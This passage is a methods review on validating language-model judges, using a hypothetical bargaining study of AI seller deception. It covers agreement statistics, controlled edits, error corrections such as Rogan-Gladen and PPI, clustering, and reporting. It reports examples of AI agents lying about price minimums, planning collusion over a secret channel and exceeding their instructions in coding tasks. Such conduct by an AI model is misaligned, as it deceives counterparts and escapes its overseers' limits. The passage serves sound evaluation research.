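On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain most of this gap. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77.

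The rest of the difference probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people had called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Converting the kappa of 0.511 back to raw agreement gives about 67%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. The warning about raw agreement is still sound, but researchers should calculate both figures on the same cases.

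The best judge on one benchmark was not always good on another. The paper's abstract gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, but its full results show Llama 3.3 70B falling 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Ranks on MT-Bench mean little because all 21 kappas there fell between 0.376 and 0.511, while those on JudgeBench ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. JudgeBench is probably the better guide for the bargaining study, because checking a seller's claim against its instructions is more like finding the correct answer than choosing the nicer one.

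Norman and colleagues found little length bias, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict across all 21 judges. This doesn't show that adding words has no effect. Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless text and measured a length bias of about 0.13 in recent MiniMax models and 0.547 in the smallest Qwen3 model. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but padding isolates length better than comparing answers that also differ in content. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising beyond their single prompt.

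They recommend the following minimum checks before using a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times at a temperature of zero, with caching turned off so that the service can't return a stored answer.
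4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks suit judges that compare two answers. The bargaining judge reads one transcript at a time, so researchers using it would have to adapt the second and fifth checks, perhaps by swapping the order of the two agents' instructions in the prompt. Norman and colleagues also disabled or limited reasoning in the models that had it, so a judge that reasons at length may behave differently. A judge could also pass all five checks and still be unable to detect a lie in a negotiation.

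A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753 on one dataset, where people reached 0.920 with one another. Its kappa of 0.620 on another dataset is the better result, because people reached only 0.562 there. Negotiations can also be hard for people to score consistently. When two annotators scored 96 transcripts for *PieArena*, their scores correlated at 0.64 for the number of lies and 0.76 for reputation.

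The agreement statistic also has to suit the way cases were assigned to human raters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that Cohen's kappa assumes the same two raters label every case. If five people divide the bargaining transcripts among themselves, a measure designed for several raters, such as Krippendorff's alpha, is more appropriate.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) checks whether the judge's errors affect its result. The judge reads one message at a time and records how much money an agent has committed. On 60 randomly chosen turns, the judge was off by an average of $0.22, compared with a difference of $0.10 between two people. Resampling the observed errors over whole games gave an average error of $1.76 per game, and these errors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. If every turn had been as difficult as those in the hardest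 groups, the error would have been $14.07, and the main conclusion would still have held.

Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers put too much trust in judges' explanations and in correlations with human judgments. A convincing explanation gives a result only face validity, which means that the result looks plausible. Earlier studies had tested whether judges' explanations were coherent or stable, but not whether the explanations reflected how the judge reached its verdict. A judge might write that the seller "misrepresented its minimum" without having compared the seller's claim with the instructions.

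A correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings provides convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same thing agree. This evidence is only as good as the human ratings, and reviews of how researchers collect them have found vague instructions and missing or conflicting definitions. The correlation can also look artificially high when people are very uncertain about their labels, and it doesn't show what the two sets of scores have in common. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse one quality with another, such as fluency with relevance.

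Careful annotators sometimes reach different verdicts, so a model judge that differs from one of them isn't necessarily wrong. It seems unfair to demand more of the judge than of a second person, which is a good reason to compare judges with a human baseline instead of expecting perfect agreement. That comparison doesn't show that the annotators were measuring the right thing.

Disagreement between annotators also means different things for different constructs. The bargaining study defines deception by reference to written instructions, so annotators who disagree can check the facts and either correct a mistake or clarify the rubric. Annotators who disagree about cooperation may simply hold different, reasonable views. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that model judges, which tend to agree with one another more than people do, can hide such differences. For a subjective rating, researchers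 should therefore report the spread of the human scores as well as their average.

### When the behaviour is rare

Kappa can be close to zero even when raw agreement is above 90%. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents went beyond their instructions, for example by installing software that the task didn't require. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority label with Gemini 3 Flash's label.

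| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required files or reading unnecessary ones | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Changing the computing environment unnecessarily | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Using excessive resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

Do and colleagues explain that violations of the last two kinds were so rare that chance agreement was high, and a few disagreements could therefore lower kappa to zero or below.

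That is true, but these low kappas are also a warning. If both figures for environment changes come from the same 200 runs, the negative kappa means that the judge and the people never flagged the same run, since agreement on even one violation would have made it positive. The figures fit, for example, a sample in which people flagged one run and the judge flagged 14 others. The judge may be able to detect such violations, but this sample provides no evidence that it can.

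Researchers disagree about what to report instead. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), human raters agreed on 99.0% of labels for one quality but had a kappa of 0.17, so the paper relies mainly on another coefficient, Gwet's AC1. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, the version of kappa that assumes two raters would agree half the time by chance. By contrast, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa because it is supposed to handle unbalanced labels well.

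The alternatives to kappa, PABAK and AC1, can make a useless judge look excellent. One example is the earlier judge that labels all 200 bargaining episodes "not deceptive" without reading them, when people find 20 deceptive. Its raw agreement is 90%. Its kappa is zero, which seems right, but its PABAK is 2 × 0.90 − 1, or 0.80. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average rate at which the two raters use the label. Here q is 5%, so chance agreement is 9.5%, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89.

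It is safest to report the full table of counts, along with sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive episodes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of honest episodes that it does not flag. For the original bargaining judge, both are 90% (18 of 20 and 162 of 180). Each needs a margin of error, because a judge that flags the only two deceptive episodes in a sample has a sensitivity of 100%, but two episodes are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably.

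If deception is rare, people should label extra transcripts likely to contain it, such as those the judge flagged. They also need to label a random sample of the unflagged ones to find lies the judge missed.

### Controlled edits

Agreement on existing transcripts can't show which features a judge responds to. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have to edit the text to find out. A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the construct being measured, and otherwise keep it. They say earlier studies had mostly tested only whether judges ignored irrelevant changes.

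The seven judges were meant to measure whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by removing "may". Neutral edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Models wrote and checked the edits, but three people decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed, without knowing which sentence had been edited. None of the judges came from the same model family as the models that wrote or checked the edits.

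The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the neutral edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. They detected 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that made a claim more confident. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the edits that should have mattered.

Chen and colleagues tested mainly small, inexpensive models, so a frontier judge might do considerably better. Their method may also understate what the judges detected. The researchers converted each judge's graded score into a verdict using a cut-off that left at least 90% of neutral edits without effect, so a judge could have lowered its score slightly without crossing the cut-off.

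Researchers need both percentages. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% on neutral edits and 0% on important ones, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores the reverse. An average of the two percentages would give both judges 50%.

For the bargaining study, a pair of edits could look like this:

| Version | Seller's minimum in its instructions | Seller's message | Correct label |
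|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $40 | "I can't go below $48." | Deceptive |
| Neutral edit | $40 | "$48 is the lowest I can go." | Deceptive |
| Edit that changes the construct | $48 | "I can't go below $48." | Not deceptive |

The last version changes only the instructions that the judge sees. A judge that treats any firm refusal as a lie will give this version the wrong label. The transcript must contain no other false claim, and people should confirm all three labels without knowing which version is the original.

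Neutral edits are hard to write. Chen and colleagues tried padding sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", but these phrases add claims. In the first batch of 46 sentences, most annotators thought about two thirds of the edits had changed the claim. The researchers eventually excluded edits that added length because people couldn't agree on them. In a negotiation, a filler such as "as I told you before" could be a lie.

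To test how well a benchmark's preferences could be predicted without understanding the answers, Chen and colleagues also trained simple programs to pick the preferred answer in each pair from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Across four public benchmarks, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on MT-Bench's human votes. RewardBench's designers had tried to remove the advantage of longer answers, but this left a different shortcut, because the shorter answer was preferred in 59.7% of pairs.

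These results show that such shortcuts can produce some agreement with people, but they don't prove that judges use them. The judges tested by Norman and colleagues agreed with MT-Bench's clear preferences about 80% to 85% of the time, well above 67%, and people may have good reasons to prefer a certain length. Before relying on their judge's 90%, the bargaining researchers should check how well the number of messages alone predicts the human labels. If deceptive negotiations are usually longer, a judge could match those labels fairly well just by flagging long ones.

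### Logged outcomes

The log can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text, as the automatic task checks did in *GAUGE*.

A script could check for the simplest lies in the bargaining study by finding sentences that state a minimum price and comparing the figure with the seller's instructions. The judge's labels should match the script's on those sentences. A broader test is to compare the prices that sellers with the same true minimum get. If buyers believe false claims about that minimum, prices should be higher in episodes the judge labels deceptive.

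The judge must not see the final price in this test, or it might infer a lie from a good deal. The researchers should also run the test separately within each half of the study, because the private channel could affect both prices and deception. Even then, a link between labels and prices would only partly support the claim that the judge measures deception. An aggressive seller might both lie more and bargain harder, so a judge that detected only aggression could still pass the test.

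A judge's labels may also be correct even when they don't predict outcomes. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in a cooperative task a secret channel. A judge scored the conversations for collusion, while a formula measured how much the agents' choices had harmed the group. The agents often planned to collude in their messages but didn't act on those plans, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The judge may have identified the plans correctly. Similarly, a seller's lie is still a lie if the buyer ignores it and the price doesn't change. Before concluding that the judge is wrong because a prediction failed, the bargaining researchers should read some of the episodes labelled deceptive to see whether the buyers believed the claims.

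## Correcting results for the judge's errors

A judge can pass most of these tests and still produce the wrong rate. The bargaining judge flags 18% of the episodes without the private channel as deceptive, but people find deception in only 10% of them. Researchers who know how often the judge makes each kind of error can calculate the true rate from the judged rate.

### From the true rate to the judged rate

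Let θ be the true share of deceptive episodes, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge correctly flags a share q₁ of the deceptive episodes and wrongly flags a share 1 − q₀ of the honest ones. The expected share of flagged episodes, p, is the sum of the two:

p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

With q₀ and q₁ both at 0.9 and a true rate of 10%, p is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.10, or 18%. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

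θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Here it gives 0.08 / 0.8, or 10%.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth. When J is close to zero, a small error in any of the other numbers produces a large change in the corrected rate.

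### Different errors in each condition

If the judge's error rates are the same in both halves of the study, subtracting one judged rate from the other cancels the term 1 − q₀ and leaves the true difference multiplied by J. With J = 0.8, a real increase of 10 points would appear as 8 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

But the channel may change the judge's error rates, since extra messages give the judge more chances to mistake an honest message for a lie. Suppose people also label the 200 episodes with the channel and again find 20 deceptive. The judge again catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 54 of the 180 honest episodes, so its specificity has fallen to 0.7. The measured deception rate is then 36%, and the channel appears to raise deception by 18 percentage points when it actually has no effect.

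With human labels for all 400 episodes, the researchers could ignore the judge. A correction becomes useful if they run more episodes that only the judge reads, say 2,000 in each half. Suppose the judge flags 18% of the new episodes in one half and 36% in the other.

| | Without the channel | With the channel | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate | 18% | 36% | 18 points |
| Corrected with each half's own error rates | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
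| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 0.8 | −3% | 23% | 26 points |

Pooling the error rates makes the result worse than no correction, because dividing the false 18-point gap by a J of 0.7 widens it to about 26 points. The negative rate is a useful warning, but researchers will miss it if their software rounds it up to zero.

A small difference in the judge's error rates between two versions of a system can reverse a result. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version's true pass rate is 65%, 2 percentage points higher than the old version's. If the judge is 3 percentage points less sensitive on the new version's outputs, the pass rate appears to fall by a quarter of a point.

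In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) found a distortion of this kind in real data. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, under prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer, combining fixed rules with a language model, labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was fairly high at 0.916. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though with only 48 replies per prompt, this spread could be due to chance.

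A larger check on 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. Telling models that they surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, according to the scorer. When another language model relabelled the same replies, the increase was 2.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relative to that second model, the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), but Crayton had no human labels to check either model against.

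Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives what happens in general when researchers correct one group, A, with error rates measured on another group, B:

bias = (θ_A × (J_A − J_B) − (q₀_A − q₀_B)) / J_B

The correction divides any mismatch between the groups by J, so using the same error rates for both groups distorts the comparison most when the judge is poor. Fiedler tested this on biology questions with a known answer key. A judge read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own error rates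 removed this false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each group, and the difference in J between groups, all with confidence intervals. The groups shouldn't share a correction if the interval for the difference excludes zero, but an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing one. On maths questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction produced a difference of 8.9 points between the groups' results when the true difference was 0.3.

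The difference in J can be zero even when the judge's error rates differ greatly. Suppose sensitivity is 0.7 and specificity 0.9 without the channel, and the reverse with it. J is 0.6 in both cases, but a true rate of 10% would appear as 16% without the channel and 36% with it. Readers therefore need to see sensitivity and specificity separately.

### How many human labels a correction needs

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The judged episodes are only a sample of those that could have occurred, and the judge's error rates are themselves estimates from a calibration sample. Lee and colleagues combine the two sources:

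variance of θ ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of episodes that only the judge reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of honest and deceptive episodes in the calibration sample. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples.

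For the half without the channel, n is 2,000, m₀ is 180 and m₁ is 20, which gives a corrected rate of 10% ± 5.6 points. The 2,000 judged episodes account for only 14% of the variance, so running more would hardly help. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 77%, because nearly all the episodes are honest. With the channel, where J is lower, the margin grows to ±10.9 points. The corrected effect of the channel is therefore 0 ± 12 points. The correction removes the false effect, but the researchers can't rule out a real one of 10 points in either direction.

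Lee and colleagues say that about 200 calibration cases are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when the judge flags 30% of cases and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Their formula also seems to require about 200 cases of each kind, or 400 in total, to reach that width. Smaller samples can leave the estimate too imprecise to be useful. When Crayton corrected another comparison using 48 labelled replies per prompt, the estimated effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

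It may be better not to use the judge at all. The 200 human labels from the half without the channel alone give a rate of 10% ± 4.2 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, even an unlimited number of judged episodes gives a more precise estimate than the human labels only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Deception in the bargaining study is too rare for this correction to be worthwhile.

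Researchers who label a larger share of flagged episodes than of unflagged ones, to find more of the rare lies, have to correct for this when they calculate the judge's error rates. Suppose people label all 36 flagged episodes without the channel but only a random quarter of the 164 others. The unweighted labels would give a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of 69%, when both are 90%. Each labeled unflagged episode must count four times, because it also represents three that nobody labeled.

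### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error on the calibration sample and subtracts it from the judged rate:

θ = judge's rate in the new episodes − (judge's rate in the labelled sample − human rate in the labelled sample)

For the half without the channel, this is 18% − (18% − 10%) = 10%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them with the judge:

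θ = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate in the new episodes − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

Researchers choose λ to minimize the variance. For a poor judge, λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels and avoids division by a tiny J. Both versions assume that people labelled a random sample of the episodes in question.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, with large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimate for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and well-tuned PPI++ is more precise still. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give the following 95% margins for the bargaining study, with 200 labelled and 2,000 judged episodes in each half.

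| Method | Without the channel | With the channel | Effect of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.6 | ±10.9 | ±12.2 |
| PPI | ±4.6 | ±6.7 | ±8.1 |
| PPI++ | ±3.3 | ±3.9 | ±5.1 |

Only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone, and only slightly. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on real votes between chatbots, with people's choices available for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen. The researchers didn't compare these with intervals from the human labels alone, but 41 to 49 votes would give a width of roughly 0.24 to 0.26 by the usual formula. The judges in that test were weak, though, and seem to have added nothing.

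An argument for Rogan-Gladen is that it can still work when the calibration sample differs from the new data. Suppose researchers calibrate their judge on transcripts with planted lies, half of them deceptive. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, the judge flags 50% of that set, so its average error is zero. PPI therefore leaves the judge's 18% for the new episodes unchanged, while Rogan-Gladen still corrects it to 10%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations, and Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

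The advantage holds only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of data, and the private channel shows how easily they can differ. Fiedler proves that PPI++ gains nothing from using another group's calibration either. Once PPI++ is adjusted to give unbiased results with that calibration, it becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimate, including the division by J.

Evidence from studies of agents suggests that it is risky to assume a judge's error rates are constant. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had succeeded. The judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the records and 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. In the paper's own partly simulated test of four agents, a single correction for all of them was off by up to 24.5 points and never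 ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people label a random sample of each agent's episodes kept the average error below 0.3 points.

Researchers who want to reuse an old calibration can test it first. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) suggests labelling 50 to 200 cases from each new condition and checking whether the average error after correction is zero. In the paper's test, a calibration fitted to one chatbot worked for three others but gave scores that were 0.31 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a deliberately unhelpful one. In the example, labelling 50 episodes from the half with the channel would give an estimate of the judge's average error to within about 13 points. That would probably reveal the 18-point shift, but it could easily miss a 9-point shift.

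The bargaining researchers don't have to take a side in this dispute, because they hold all the transcripts and can label a random sample from each half, then apply PPI++ to each half separately. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when the labelled cases come from elsewhere and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of cases. Turning a judge's graded scores into yes-or-no labels wastes information. Landesberg and Narayan got intervals about nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's by fitting a curve from the judge's scores to the reference labels.

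### Episodes that are not independent

All the margins above treat each episode as a separate piece of evidence. But ten negotiations over the same chair, with the same instructions, will tend to turn out alike. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the cost, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (k − 1)

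Here k is the number of episodes per cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between episodes in the same cluster. Suppose the 200 labelled episodes in one half come from 20 scenarios, each run ten times, with a ρ of 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 200 episodes give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margin on the human rate grows from 4.2 to 7.0 points.

Clustered standard errors estimate this loss of precision from the data. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the calculation starts with the ordinary standard error and adjusts it using every pair of results from the same cluster. The standard error grows if paired results tend to fall on the same side of the average. If results within a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, the standard error stays the same. On a reading test with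 many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Ignoring clusters of related tasks produces false discoveries. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations, and clustering by project reduced this to 3.5%.

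Researchers can recover some of the lost precision through the design of the study. If they run every scenario both with and without the channel, they can compare the two deception rates within each scenario, so a scenario that always provokes lying affects both rates equally. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible. They can't help if half the scenarios appear only with the channel and half only without it.

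Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The 20 bargaining scenarios are below this minimum, and running more scenarios with fewer repeats would be a better use of the same budget. For small datasets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

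Episodes can belong to more than one cluster. For example, in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, each set of instructions appeared in many episodes with different partners. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) has a similar overlap between survey questions and the invented people who answer them, and handles it by clustering on both at once. The large effects remained statistically significant after this correction, but several small ones did not.

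When a result also includes a correction for the judge's errors, resampling is often the simplest way to get a confidence interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, instead of single observations. The bargaining researchers could draw whole scenarios with replacement, recalculate the judge's errors and the corrected rates for each draw, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results would reflect the uncertainty from both the judged episodes and the calibration sample, and would account for clustering. Every agent in the study runs on the same model, so no standard error can show whether a different model would respond to the channel in the same way.

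### Errors that no correction can repair

Every method here assumes that the human labels are correct. Suppose the real deception rate is 12.5% and people miss one lie in five. They find 10%, and even a perfect correction returns 10%. Adding more human labels narrows the interval around 10% but does not move the estimate closer to 12.5%. If people miss a larger share of the lies in the longer transcripts that the channel produces, their errors will also bias the estimated effect of the channel. Small effects are especially sensitive to labeling errors. In Crayton's data, changing seven of 600 reference labels would have erased the 2.3-point increase.

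Correcting for the judge's errors also doesn't help when a study measures the wrong thing. One of Crayton's prompts allowed the models to answer as if the invented film or city existed. A made-up detail was then a legitimate response, not a sign of giving in to pressure, so Crayton declined to treat the comparison as a measure of pressure, however accurate the labels were.

In the bargaining study, the annotators might count quoted lies as deception, as the judge does. The estimated error would then be zero, and the correction would not remove the channel's false effect. The researchers would have to rewrite the definition, relabel the calibration sample and rerun the judge.

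## Reporting a model-judged measure that is not the main result

Readers can't tell whether a judge makes errors like these unless researchers report how they checked it, and most don't report checking it against people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG), which covers tasks such as translation, summarisation and dialogue. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a model judge and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% compared the judge with people.

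These are shares of all the 2025 papers, so about a third of those that used a judge validated it. From 2020 to 2025, 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge did so. Many of the others could probably have validated theirs without hiring anyone new. In 179 papers, the researchers had both a judge and human raters but didn't compare their ratings, and in about three quarters of these papers both had rated at least one of the same qualities.

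Language models did most of the reading for this survey. When people checked 110 of the papers, the models' final answers matched theirs 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge and 90% of the time on whether it used human evaluation. The three-point lead of judges over human evaluation is therefore too small to be sure of. Papers with a judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation, after accounting for year, task and venue, so judges haven't simply replaced people.

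The survey covers four language-processing conferences and doesn't single out multi-agent studies. The nearest evidence for those comes from Larooij and Törnberg's review, which found that many social simulations relied on subjective impressions alone. Using only one judge also seems common. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers and found only one that combined several judges' verdicts into a final label.

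### Deciding whether a measure is secondary

Researchers may skip validation because they consider the judge's scores a minor part of the paper. They can test whether that is true by crossing out every number that depends on the judge and rereading the abstract. If a claim in the abstract no longer has support, the measure isn't secondary.

As originally planned, the bargaining study fails this test because it was meant to measure the private channel's effect on both earnings and deception. Without the deception scores, an abstract that read "the channel raises sellers' earnings and makes deception more common" would lose its second half. Changing it to "the channel raises sellers' earnings by making it easier to lie" wouldn't help, because the explanation would still depend on the judge. The researchers could either validate the deception scores as a main result or write a paper about earnings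 and use the scores only to help interpret them.

A measure can pass this test and still affect the main result if the researchers used its scores earlier in the study. Suppose the log shows that sellers gain $10 from each deal and that 140 of the 200 negotiations in each half end in a deal. The average gain per negotiation is then $7.00 in both halves. But before calculating it, the researchers ask a judge to remove "incoherent" episodes. It removes 10 failed negotiations from the half without the channel and 30 from the half with it, perhaps because private messages make a transcript harder to follow. The averages become $7.37 and $8.24. The channel has no effect, but it appears to raise earnings by 87 cents because the judge's decisions changed which logged payoffs were included.

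Researchers should look for three other uses of the judge of this kind. If they used its scores to choose the agents' prompts or train the agents, the judge helped create the behaviour they are studying. If they compare episodes that the judge labelled "cooperative" with the rest, its labels define the treatment. If the judge selected the transcripts quoted in the paper, those examples can't serve as independent evidence that its labels are right. Researchers can still use scores in these ways, but they must validate them for that purpose.

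### How much validation each role needs

How much checking the scores need depends on the claims they have to support. In the table below, a manipulation check tests whether a treatment changed what the researchers intended it to change.

| Role of the scores | Example from the bargaining study | Validation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Headline outcome | The channel makes deception more common | Human labels from both halves, controlled edits, and a corrected estimate or one based on human labels alone |
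| Supporting evidence | Sellers may earn more because they deceive more | A random human-labelled sample from each half, with the judge's errors reported separately |
| Manipulation check | Sellers with instructions to be warm write warmer messages | A small comparison with people who don't know which instructions each seller had |
| Description | Most private messages concern price or delivery | A person reads a few dozen cases and reports the errors |

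For a main result, researchers should validate the final label used in the result, not just the smaller decisions behind it. Kutsyk and Zieliński did this for the judges behind their main results on models' self-reports, using four human and two AI raters. They point out that most of the smaller decisions could be right while the method of combining them is wrong. If a deception judge decides ten checklist items per episode, gets each right 95% of the time, and makes its errors independently, it will get all ten right in only about 60% of episodes.

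The checks should also cover every condition that the paper compares. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow research integrity norms when prompts push them to break them. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. As judges, GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.857 with the majority of the annotators, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.868. Agreement was lowest for requests that hid their purpose, which an overall kappa would not have shown. The paper also reports missing cases. All three people labelled 997 responses, but Opus gave a valid verdict on only 973 of these.

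Supporting evidence needs nearly as much care as the main result when it is used to explain why something happened. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploratory claims, claims about mechanisms and claims that inform policy, and argue that each needs stronger evidence than the one before. For example, "Sellers who had the channel also received more deceptive labels" is an exploratory observation, but "The channel works by enabling deception" is a claim about a mechanism, which a few spot checks can't support.

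A manipulation check often needs less validation, because the difference between conditions should be large. If people can't tell the sellers instructed to be warm from the others, the instruction has probably failed, whatever the judge's scores are. The judge must not see the instructions, because it may base its scores on them instead of on the sellers' behavior. Some treatments can be checked without a judge. For example, the log already shows whether agents used a private channel. If researchers use the scores to exclude sellers who weren't warm enough, the scores determine which data are analyzed and need much stronger validation.

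A modest error rate may do no harm when a measure is used only for description. If the judge assigns a tenth of the private messages to the wrong topic, readers will still learn roughly what the agents discussed. However, other researchers may later cite a descriptive number as a finding, so its name should make clear how it was measured.

### What the published guidance requires

There is no settled standard for reporting such measures. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and its draft guidance is voluntary. The most detailed advice comes from researchers, who did not write it specifically for multi-agent studies.

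For example, *LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, sets out 45 questions on five cards. The first covers the setting and the people the evaluation affects, and the second covers the concept being measured and its criteria. The other three cover trial versions of the judge, the final version, and how well that version works. Some questions are easy to overlook, such as whether the researchers should measure the concept at all, whether they changed the criteria after seeing the judge's results, and when they decided to stop adjusting the judge.

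Chehbouni and colleagues warn that researchers often treat judges as validated by earlier studies and use them on new tasks without rechecking them. They set no universal minimum for agreement, because the acceptable level depends on the task and on how researchers will use the scores. They developed the cards for summarisation, safety training and data labelling, and caution that the cards may not suit every other use. A multi-agent study would also need to report at least which agents' messages and private instructions the judge saw.

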